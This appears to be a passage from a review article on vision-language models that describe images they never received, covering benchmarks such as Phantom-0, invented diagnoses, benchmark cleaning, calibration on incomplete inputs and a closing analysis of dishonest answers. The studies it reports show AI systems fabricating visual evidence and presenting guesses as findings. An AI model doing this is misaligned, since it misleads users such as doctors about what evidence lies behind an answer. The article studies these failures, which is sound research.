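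The final answer in a mirage can be correct. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, includes a question about what process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports the answer. Without the image, a model answered that a flash flood or mudflow was responsible, and cited exposed roots and uprooted trees. The flood is a sound inference from the words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" in the question, but the model invented the roots and trees, which happen to match the picture.

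### How often models describe missing images

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions without images to models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If a question could also be read as a general one, such as what phase the moon is in, they added a request to answer from the image.

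GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate, the share of responses that did neither, averaged more than 60%. This measure is approximate because it would count a confident response that describes no image and leaves out one that describes an invented image in hedged language.

Different models invented different things, which leaves little doubt that the effect is real. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described its branching fibres. When asked about a celestial object, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro also gave a count of 98 people in a crowd.

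Mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added an instruction of a kind common in evaluations, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the developer interface, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that advantage. Both additions imply an image exists, so the prompts were misleading, but they gave the models no reason to invent what the image showed.

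Later studies found similar rates on broader tests. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples that included blank and unrelated images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 45.0% to 88.2% for ten models given blank or wrong images, before the training that the paper proposes. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge model a caption of the image each model had received, so a response that correctly described the wrong picture didn't count as a mirage.

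### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image they had not supplied and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

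The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, so these results don't show how often Gemini would invent a disease after an ordinary failed upload. They do show that, with this prompt, it tended to invent diseases rather than normal results. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this is because images get into training collections for being noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question is one that shows a disease. If they are right, a model trained mostly on routine screening images should invent more normal results, which could be tested.

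An invented normal result is also dangerous. Asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray in Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a formal report that found nothing acutely wrong with the heart or lungs. A patient with pneumonia whose X-ray failed to upload would be worse off with that report than with a false alarm that led to a second look.

### High scores without pictures

Some of these inventions lead to correct answers often enough to produce high benchmark scores. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

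mirage score = 100% × (accuracy without images) / (accuracy with images)

On six benchmarks, three medical and three general, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and tended to be highest for the medical ones.

These ratios include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 456 right (43.8%) without the images, compared with 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 71%. But the questions have five options, so blind guessing would score 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies leaves 23.8 and 41.5. Without the images, GPT-5.1 therefore kept 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test of reading images.

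The researchers also report that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded what images added. Counts elsewhere in the paper imply two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, it scored 37.9% without images, and images added 39.9 points.

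How much accuracy models keep without the image depends heavily on the questions. Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 points. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, examined the effect of wording by keeping 540 images fixed and varying the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image: one based on the original question, one on simpler sub-questions, one on both, and one on the image alone.

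With the images, all eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on these. Without the images, six open models scored between 1% and 9% on every version of the questions, including the original. To save money, the researchers didn't run the commercial models without images.

Singla and colleagues report lower figures than the 70% to 80% above partly because they asked for open-ended answers, which gave the models no options to compare or guess from. Their low figures also aren't evidence that the models noticed the missing images, because an invented wrong answer and a refusal to answer both score zero.

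In the Asadi study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test beforehand.

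This is a partial-input baseline, so its score doesn't show that other models ignore the X-rays. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the model had 100,000 examples from which to learn the benchmark's patterns. The model also wrote explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so a fluent description of an X-ray is poor evidence that a model used the image.

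### Told to guess

Researchers often test which questions a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. For the first method, they told GPT-5.1 in the prompt that the image had been removed, and asked for its best guess and the reason for its choice.

Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the added sentence in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. If the two prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur less than once in a thousand trials. The fall is therefore probably not due to chance, but it was measured with only one model and one phrasing of the request.

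The researchers think GPT-5.1 uses hidden patterns in the questions when it acts as if an image were present, but reasons more cautiously from the text when it treats its answer as a guess. This explanation is possible, but others fit equally well.

One possible explanation is that describing a typical image is a good way to guess. The typical slide for a given question will often show the typical answer, so a model that invents one may reach that answer more reliably than a model that weighs the options one by one. In that case, the model uses the same knowledge under both prompts. Another possibility is that telling the model the image is missing contributes little to the fall. The added sentence also included requests for a guess and a reason, either of which could have changed how the model reached its answer. Telling the model only that the image was missing would help separate these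 effects.

Models may also have declined to choose an option in some cases, which would count as wrong. In the choices-only experiments by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, though, some models declined more often when they weren't told in the prompt that the question was missing.

Whatever the cause, a benchmark designer who asks GPT-5.1 to guess in order to find questions it can answer without an image will miss some of them.

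### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to repair existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training data, and remove the questions it can answer too.
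4. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three models and three benchmarks, skipping the optional step. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

Many of those removals could be due to luck. On a question with five options, a model that guesses at random is wrong 80% of the time. Three such models are all wrong 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so the filter would remove about 49% of a benchmark even if the text contained no clues to the answers. With five models, it would remove 67%.

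The models in this comparison did better than random guessing, so luck doesn't fully explain their scores. If the benchmarks contained a fixed set of questions whose text gives away the answer, the models should mostly succeed on the same ones. The table compares the number of questions left with the number expected if each model succeeded independently of the others.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 right without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Expected to be left | Actually left |
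|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 456 | 468 | 335 | 219 | 240 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 877 | 984 | 758 | 354 | 514 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 829 | 858 | 772 | 251 | 428 |

On MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, the successes overlap a good deal, as they would if some questions contain clues to their answers that any capable model can use. On MicroVQA, they overlap little more than they would by chance, which suggests that many of the removed questions had no obvious flaw.

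*Humanity's Sixth Sense* directly checks for luck by running a model three times without images on each of 522 tasks. The model succeeded at least once on 67 tasks but all three times on only four, so removing all 67 would discard mostly sound questions.

The filter also changes the kinds of questions that remain, which affects scores on the cleaned benchmarks. These are the accuracies with images, before and after cleaning.

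| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The MMMU-Pro column is good evidence that the models use images. They got about 70% right on questions that none of them had answered correctly without the image, where guessing among four options would average 25%.

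None of the three MicroVQA scores is clearly different from the 20% that guessing would earn, since with 240 questions chance alone typically moves a score by about 2.6 points. But this doesn't show that the models can't read microscope images at all, because the filter lowers their scores. When a model can't make out a slide, it may fall back on the answer it would have given without one. The filter has removed every question for which that answer was right, so on the remaining questions the fallback is always wrong. A model that reads some slides and falls back on its usual answer for the rest can therefore score below 20%.

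GPT-5.1's own results confirm that the remaining questions are unusual. Before cleaning, it got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with images, but only 37 of those are among the 240 left, so the other 604 were among the 802 removed. It had answered 456 of the removed questions correctly without images. Even if it got all of those right again with images, it also got at least 148 of the other 346 right, or 43%, compared with 15.4% of the questions that remain. GPT-5.1 had failed both groups without images, and the filter removed the 346 only because a Gemini model had answered them.

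The remaining questions are probably harder, or have answers that seem unlikely from the text. Some may have wrong answer keys, since good models tend to "fail" such questions with or without the image.

Asadi and colleagues concede that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a poor benchmark, and that cleaned scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They also report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. The models that swapped places ended up 1.1 and 2.0 points apart, which is within the noise for sets of about 400 to 500 questions. The more solid finding is that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro disappeared.

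Requiring repeated success, as Ovcharov's filter for the Ukrainian law exam did, would reduce the role of luck. A random guesser with four options would be right at least five times out of eight on only about 3% of questions.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also ignore an image that is present, which is harder to detect because its answer looks the same as one based on the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, using probes. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict something about a model from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input.

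To train a probe, the researchers needed examples of responses that did and didn't use the image, so they asked the model each question with and without it. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its response to the image as mirage-like. If the model pointed out that the image was missing or said it couldn't answer without one, they labelled its response to the image as grounded. They also had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times, and looked for pairs of wordings that led to different labels. The questions in each pair share an image and have almost the same meaning, so a probe can't tell them apart merely by recognising the topic.

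Simple probes trained on these pairs identified the label with 57% to 81% accuracy, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier that saw only the words of the responses got between 45% and 67%. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached up to 97%, but the labels also come from comparing the two responses, so these probes may just be detecting that the model declined to answer when the image was absent.

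The labels are also uncertain. If a model reads an X-ray properly and finds what it would have guessed without the image, it gives the same answer with and without it, and so is labelled mirage-like.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores vision and answers from the text. In the other, it forms something like an internal picture and answers from that. Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions that reveal little about their answers. They measured how much the questions reveal by comparing the probability that Ovis answers correctly after reading the question with its probability after reading only the prompt "What is the answer?" On a geometric average, the question text multiplied this probability by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and by 0.66 on VQA-RAD, lowering it. If the text doesn't help and the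 model still gives the same answer with and without the image, an imagined picture is one possible source of that answer.

The idea would fit the finding that GPT-5.1 does better when nobody tells it that the image is missing. But the evidence comes from comparing benchmarks that also differ in many other ways. The researchers call the idea a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the activations and observing the effect on the answers.

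### Why some tests find mostly refusals

In one study, models rarely answered without the image. *Seeing Is Solving* (Croteau and Heffernan) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 4, on 376 middle-school maths problems whose figures contain information missing from the text. Each model attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. Without the figure, the models declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts.

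One problem asks for the length of a wire bent around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle. The figure shows the wire forming a row of semicircular bumps, so the answer is 62.8 inches. In one attempt without the figure, o3 assumed a plain rectangle and answered 36, a kind of mistake the models usually avoided.

More recent models have done much worse on a different test. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. With the images removed, only 2,888 of 31,248 responses, or 9.2%, cited the missing evidence and withheld an answer. The rate varied widely between models, but given the total, at most five of the 28 can have responded this way to more than half of the questions.

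Without the images, the models' average accuracy fell by 14.5 points, from about 35.5% to about 21%. They kept roughly 59% of their accuracy even though the designers had tried to remove or revise questions answerable from the text alone.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference between these results.

| Test | What the prompt asked for | Responses that pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|
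| Phantom-0 | An answer to the question | Under 40% on average |
| Phantom-0 with the added instruction | Statements based on the visual evidence | 10% or less for most models |
| School maths | A solution, or a list of what was missing | 95.4% to 98.9% |
| Laboratory science | A careful reading of the images and the correct answer | 9.2% |

The Phantom-0 figures also include responses that merely expressed uncertainty, so the true share that mentioned a missing image may be lower.

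Both the maths test and the laboratory test required responses in a fixed format. The maths format had a field for whether the problem was solvable, and the instructions told models to mark that field false and list the missing information if they couldn't solve the problem. The laboratory format had fields only for an analysis and a final answer. A model could still write in either field that the image was missing, but neither the format nor the instructions prompted it to do so.

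Inviting models to decline may also lead them to decline when they have what they need. In the maths study, they declined 6.7% to 31.7% of the time even when the figure was supplied. Grok 4 had the highest rate both with the figure and without it. Some of the refusals with the figure supplied may be honest admissions that the model couldn't read it, but others are probably false abstentions.

How a model responds to a missing image also depends on the question. A maths problem without its figure often lacks a number needed to start the calculation. A question about the type of fracture in an X-ray can be answered by naming any common type. Ben-Levi and colleagues' reworded questions suggest that even small changes in phrasing can determine whether a model notices that the image is missing.

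None of these studies varied the format, the questions and the models one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Newer models do use images when they have them. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which has 960 multiple-choice questions, GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them. But that test measured only accuracy, and a model can depend on images for its correct answers without reporting when one is missing. A more informative experiment would give the laboratory questions to the same 28 models again, with and without the images, and add a field for marking a question as unanswerable.

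## Calibration when part of the evidence is missing

The right confidence for an answer depends on which event the probability refers to and what information it assumes. These choices rarely matter for a complete question, because the model and the person marking the answer have the same input. When part of the input is missing, a confidence of 80% can be right for one event or set of information and badly wrong for another.

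### The formal definition

Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Y is the correct label, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and P̂ is its confidence in that prediction. Confidence must match accuracy at every confidence level. The probability is taken over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so a model can be calibrated on one dataset and not on another.

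No finite test can check this for every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. If half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

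### Three probabilities that one number can stand for

Take an invented inference dataset in which 100 hypotheses contain the word "not", and 80 of those are contradictions. A model that sees only the hypotheses, and answers "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.8 each time, is perfectly calibrated on these 100 items. Suppose one of them is "The man is not wearing a hat." At least three probabilities are relevant to it:

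- The fragment probability, P(label | fragment), is the chance that the label is "contradiction" given only what the model can see. For a model that goes by the word "not", it is 0.8.
- The whole-input probability, P(label | whole input), also takes the premise into account. If the premise describes a man in a baseball cap, it is close to 1. If the premise describes a man with the sun on his bare head, it is close to 0.
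- The support probability is the chance that the input contains enough to establish the answer at all. Without a premise it is close to 0, because the label describes a relation between two sentences and only one of them is there.

The fragment probability is an average of whole-input probabilities over all the premises that might have come with the hypothesis:

P(label | hypothesis) = Σ P(premise | hypothesis) × P(label | hypothesis, premise)

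The 0.8 therefore reflects how the people who wrote this dataset tend to pair sentences, not whether the missing premise contradicts the hypothesis. In a second dataset, where only 40 of 100 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, the same model would still assign 0.8 to the same sentence about the hat and be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

Support can be high when confidence is low. For example, a hard maths problem may contain all the information needed to solve it, even if a model gives its own answer only a 20% chance of being right. An inference classifier has no label for low support, since even "neutral" is a claim about how the two sentences relate.

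Someone who finds a confidence of 0.91 on the question "did" absurd is probably thinking of support. Anyone defending the model would have to appeal to the fragment probability and show that 91% of the questions that reduce to "did" have the answer the model gave.

### Calibrated on average, wrong on the fragments

The formal definition groups inputs by the model's confidence and ignores what they contain, so overconfidence on one kind of input can cancel underconfidence on another. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, all with 90% confidence. Of these, 950 are complete, and it gets 875 right (92%). The other 50 are missing the words that determine the answer, and it gets 25 right (50%). In total it gets 900 right, or 90%, so its ECE is zero even though it is overconfident by 40 percentage points on the incomplete questions.

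Most test sets contain no damaged questions, and then the model's confidence on them doesn't affect its measured calibration at all.

One experiment shows how much calibration can change when the evidence takes a different form. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, 4,500 questions about photos. They then replaced each photo with a written description, and finally with an image generated from that description.

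| Supplied with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The photo | 88.29% | 0.088 |
| A description of the photo | 72.30% | 0.254 |
| An image generated from the description | 84.36% | 0.149 |

The generated image can't contain more information about the original photo than the description did, although the generator may fill in likely details. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model is overconfident partly because it handles input without an image badly, not just because information was lost.

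ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and equals it if the model is miscalibrated in the same direction in every bin. If LLaVA was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97% with the photo, 98% with the description and 99% with the generated image. In that case, its confidence barely changed between inputs, and its calibration worsened and then recovered because its accuracy did.

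Kim and colleagues also trained an add-on that predicts, from the text, the internal signals that an image might have produced. On multiple-choice exam questions without images, it cut LLaVA's ECE from 0.420 to 0.037 and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 62.2%. The comparison is uneven because the add-on had trained on 2,000 questions of the same kind with their answers. But the result still shows that a model's answers can be well calibrated when they rely on predicted signals from an image that doesn't exist.

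### Why temperature scaling doesn't repair it

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. It divides all of a model's scores by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

confidence = max over k of exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The highest score stays the highest, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Engineers choose the temperature T that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most likely. The method works very well on ordinary test data. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier with 100 classes from 16.53% to 1.26%.

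However, they explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test examples all come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) likewise describes fitting the temperature on a held-out portion of the training data. Such data contains few if any questions like "did", so those questions have little or no influence on T.

Feng and colleagues argue that temperature scaling doesn't reduce overconfidence on specific inputs such as their fragments, because it adjusts the distribution of confidence as a whole. A temperature above 1 does lower confidence on fragments, but it can't lower it only on fragments. Their model gave its answer a probability of 0.78 for the full question about Tesla and 0.91 for the fragment "did". If we assume for simplicity that there were only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 would change these figures to 0.65 and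 0.76, so confidence would still be higher on the fragment. Lowering the fragment's figure to 0.55 would take a temperature of about 11.5, which would also lower the full question's to 0.53 and make the model's confidence nearly useless.

With more than two options, changing the temperature T can occasionally reverse which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. But T is the same for every input, so it carries no information about whether words are missing. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, a method that only converts old confidence figures into new ones can't tell complete questions from damaged ones either, because both start at 90% and get the same new figure. To separate them, a method needs some other signal about the input.

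### Why training leaves confidence high

During training, a classifier's loss on an example is usually −log(p), where p is the probability it gives the correct label. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss just by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy on new examples doesn't match that confidence.

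Guo and colleagues observed the effect on new data. Late in training, one image classifier's loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, which means its probabilities were becoming less trustworthy even as its accuracy improved. Deeper and wider networks had worse calibration, as did those trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The researchers don't claim to have shown that these factors cause the problem.

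Feng and colleagues give overfitting as one explanation for confidence on fragments. Another is that networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, as image classifiers are on random noise. To test the overfitting explanation, they ran input reduction on copies of their SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data. If overfitting late in training were responsible, the early copies should have behaved better. The early copies gave similar results, so Feng and colleagues concluded that models need training objectives designed with uncertainty in mind. They tested only one model on one task, but the result makes late overfitting an unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

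Even ideal training might not make a model well calibrated on incomplete inputs. Guo and colleagues point out that the average loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true probability of each label given the input. This encourages calibration only on inputs that occur in the data. If no question in the data consists of just the word "did", the model's answer to that input does not affect the loss.

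### What a model loses by ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues use two propositions to make this argument precise for questions about images. The first compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it.

Write V for the image, Q for the question and A for the answer. The best model that uses the image gives each answer its true probability given both V and Q. Its average loss is the conditional entropy H(A | Q, V), which measures how uncertain the answer remains when both are known. The best model that ignores the image can only give each answer its true probability given Q, so its average loss is H(A | Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

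loss gap = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the gap is small.

Suppose the answer is yes or no, the image always settles it, and the question alone predicts it with probability p. Then H(A | Q, V) is zero, and the gap in bits is

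−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits.

| How often the question alone predicts the answer | Loss gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |

At 99%, a model that never uses the image comes within 0.08 bits per question of the best possible loss. The same calculation works for text. If 80% of hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, the rest divide evenly between the other two labels, and the premise always determines the label, then ignoring the premise adds 0.92 bits to the loss. It would add 1.58 bits if the three labels were equally likely.

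One ideal model outputs the probability given the whole input, and the other outputs the probability given only the fragment. Both are perfectly calibrated on the training distribution, meaning that each is right as often as its confidence implies. So their calibration can't show which one uses the image, even when the gap between their losses is large.

If the image carries any information about the answer, a model that uses it can reach a lower loss than one that ignores it, even if the difference is small. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows only that a model can ignore images and still be nearly optimal, not that training will produce such a model. They suggest that training tends in that direction because the language part of the model has already learned a great deal from text, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from. Current models do use images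 on many questions, so this tendency clearly doesn't always prevail.

The size of the gap in real datasets is also hard to estimate. Across the ten subject areas Ahmed and colleagues studied, the image raised accuracy most on scanned documents and least on expert medical questions. The small gain on the medical questions could mean that those images add little information, or that the models couldn't read them, in which case the true gap could be large. Ahmed and colleagues don't treat these gains as estimates of the mutual information.

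### The answer nobody trained

The second proposition follows from the definition of the loss. If every training example includes an image that its question is about, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds when the image is missing or unrelated to the question. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one declines to answer in those cases and the other invents a diagnosis.

The next step is an assumption, and Ahmed and colleagues introduce it with the word "Suppose". They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that its training makes likely for that question:

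P(a | q, no image) = ∫ P(a | q, v) × P̂(v | q) dv

where P̂(v | q) is the model's learned sense of which images go with question q. If one kind of image is much more likely than any other, the result is roughly the answer for that image. A question about a missing chest X-ray would get the answer that fits the likeliest chest X-ray.

A model that fills in a missing image can be much more confident if it settles on one possible image than if it averages over all of them. Suppose 70% of the X-rays that come with a certain question show an opacity. A model that averages over all the X-rays would say "opacity" with 70% confidence, which is the correct fragment probability. A model that settles on the single most likely X-ray could say it with 99% confidence. So imputation could explain what a model invents, but it would explain overconfidence only if the model also behaves as if only one image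 were possible.

One experiment by Ahmed and colleagues fits the idea that ordinary training doesn't teach models to decline. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions that always had the right image, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. But the training answers were very short, typically three tokens, so the model may just have learned to reply briefly. Instructing the original model to answer directly was enough to raise its rate to 89.9%. The original rate of 44.7% also shows that released models don't always answer as if the image were valid, even where the standard loss doesn't penalize doing so.

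### Stated and internal confidence

A chat model's stated confidence often disagrees with the probabilities it assigns while writing the answer.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 open models stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability they assigned to their chosen answer. Across individual questions in eight tasks with fixed answer options, the average correlation was 0.135, which means that one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was somewhat higher in models trained to follow instructions than in their base models, although the difference could be due to chance. The instruction-trained models' stated confidence was clearly less well calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the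 base models.

This correlation is weak partly because a model that rates its confidence 9 or 10 on everything leaves almost no variation to compare. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Some small models can barely produce a confidence figure. In a pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), SmolVLM gave a readable one on only one question in five, even with the best of three prompts.

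The internal figure isn't the model's true confidence either. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The activations predicted the model's stated confidence and its calibrated probability better than either figure predicted the other. Both figures therefore seem to capture only part of the information in the activations. But the activations were only modestly good at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers. Given one of each, they ranked the correct answer higher 59% of the time, where chance is 50%.

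Two projects address confidence in visual evidence, which is close to the support probability. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to give separate confidence scores for what they saw and how they reasoned about it. It also reviewed wrong answers with an overall confidence above 0.40 and found that most came from details the model had misperceived or invented. The rest came from shortcuts, in which the model relied on its expectations instead of the image.

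A separate visual confidence score is useful only if it depends on the visual evidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the analysis a model writes before giving its scores. The distribution of visual confidence scores stayed nearly the same in roughly 64% to 73% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B without VL-Calibration's training, and in 70% to 79% with it. The training evidently didn't make the scores depend more on the analysis they were supposed to assess, though some stability is reasonable because two analyses can describe the same thing in different words.

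### How wording moves the measurement

Kim and Kang showed that the context in which token probabilities are measured can reverse a study's conclusion. When they measured token confidence after the bare question, it was below accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the models looked underconfident. When they measured it inside the prompt that had produced the answers, it was above accuracy in all 20, so the models looked overconfident. In eight combinations, the change of context also reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE.

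Stated confidence is just as easy to change. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before their questions, all three raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its relation to the models' internal probabilities. Asking the models to report those probabilities didn't significantly improve the match.

A model's own text may also affect its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, had seven models reason through multiple-choice questions, then added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability of each option. A regression linked higher confidence to phrases that a reader would take for hesitation, such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let", and lower confidence to "really stuck".

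To test whether the phrases cause the confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five most strongly linked to high confidence and, in a separate test, to use them. ECE fell in six of the seven models when they were told to avoid the phrases, but also in five when they were told to use them. Phi-4 mini's results are especially hard to explain if the phrases simply raise confidence. Its average confidence was probably about 94% at first, but its accuracy and ECE imply that this was no higher than 38% when the model was told to use the phrases. Its accuracy also fell, from 66.0% to 24.5%. The experiment shows that instructions can change a model's confidence a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases.

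### What this means for the older results

These findings do not undermine the 2018 measurements, because Feng and colleagues did not ask their models to state their confidence. There was therefore no self-report that could have differed from the models' internal confidence.

The findings help explain the rise from 0.78 to 0.91 on "did". If the probability of a fixed answer can change greatly when only the surrounding text changes, some deletions will raise it for reasons unrelated to evidence, and a search that favours the least damaging deletions will tend to find them. The increase therefore need not mean that "did" was more informative to the model than the full question.

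The older results are weaker evidence about chat models. A chat model that states 90% confidence after losing half its input may say 90% about most things. To learn more, an experimenter would have to give it complete and incomplete versions of the same questions under the same prompt, and record both its stated confidence and a measure based on its probabilities or repeated answers. If only the second measure fell, the model would be registering the loss without reporting it. If neither fell, these measures would give no sign that it had registered the loss. The steady stated confidence in Nam and colleagues' mammogram test is consistent with either case.

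## What a confident answer implies about its evidence

Whether a model detects that its input is incomplete also matters for honesty. An answer can be correct, with well-calibrated confidence, and still mislead people about the evidence behind it.

Suppose a doctor sends a model a patient's symptoms and a chest scan, but the scan never arrives. The model replies that the scan shows pneumonia, and the patient does have pneumonia. The doctor had already put the chance at 70% from the symptoms, and assumes that a scan reading is right 90% of the time whether or not the patient is ill. Treating the reply as new evidence, the doctor calculates

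(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95

But if the model had only the same symptoms to go on, its reply adds no evidence, and the figure should have stayed at 70%. The doctor has counted the symptoms twice because the model presented a conclusion drawn from them as a finding from a scan.

### Three faults

An answer like this can be dishonest in three ways:

1. Insincerity: it asserts something the speaker doesn't believe.
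2. False evidence: it implies that the speaker has seen evidence it hasn't seen.
3. A hidden guess: it doesn't disclose that the answer is a guess.

They often occur together, but they can also come apart.

| Answer | Insincere? | False evidence? | Hidden guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The scan shows pneumonia" (no scan arrived, and the diagnosis is right) | Only if the model registered that there was no scan | Yes | Yes |
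| "The scan is blurred, but my guess is pneumonia" (no scan arrived) | Only if the model registered that there was no scan | Yes | No |
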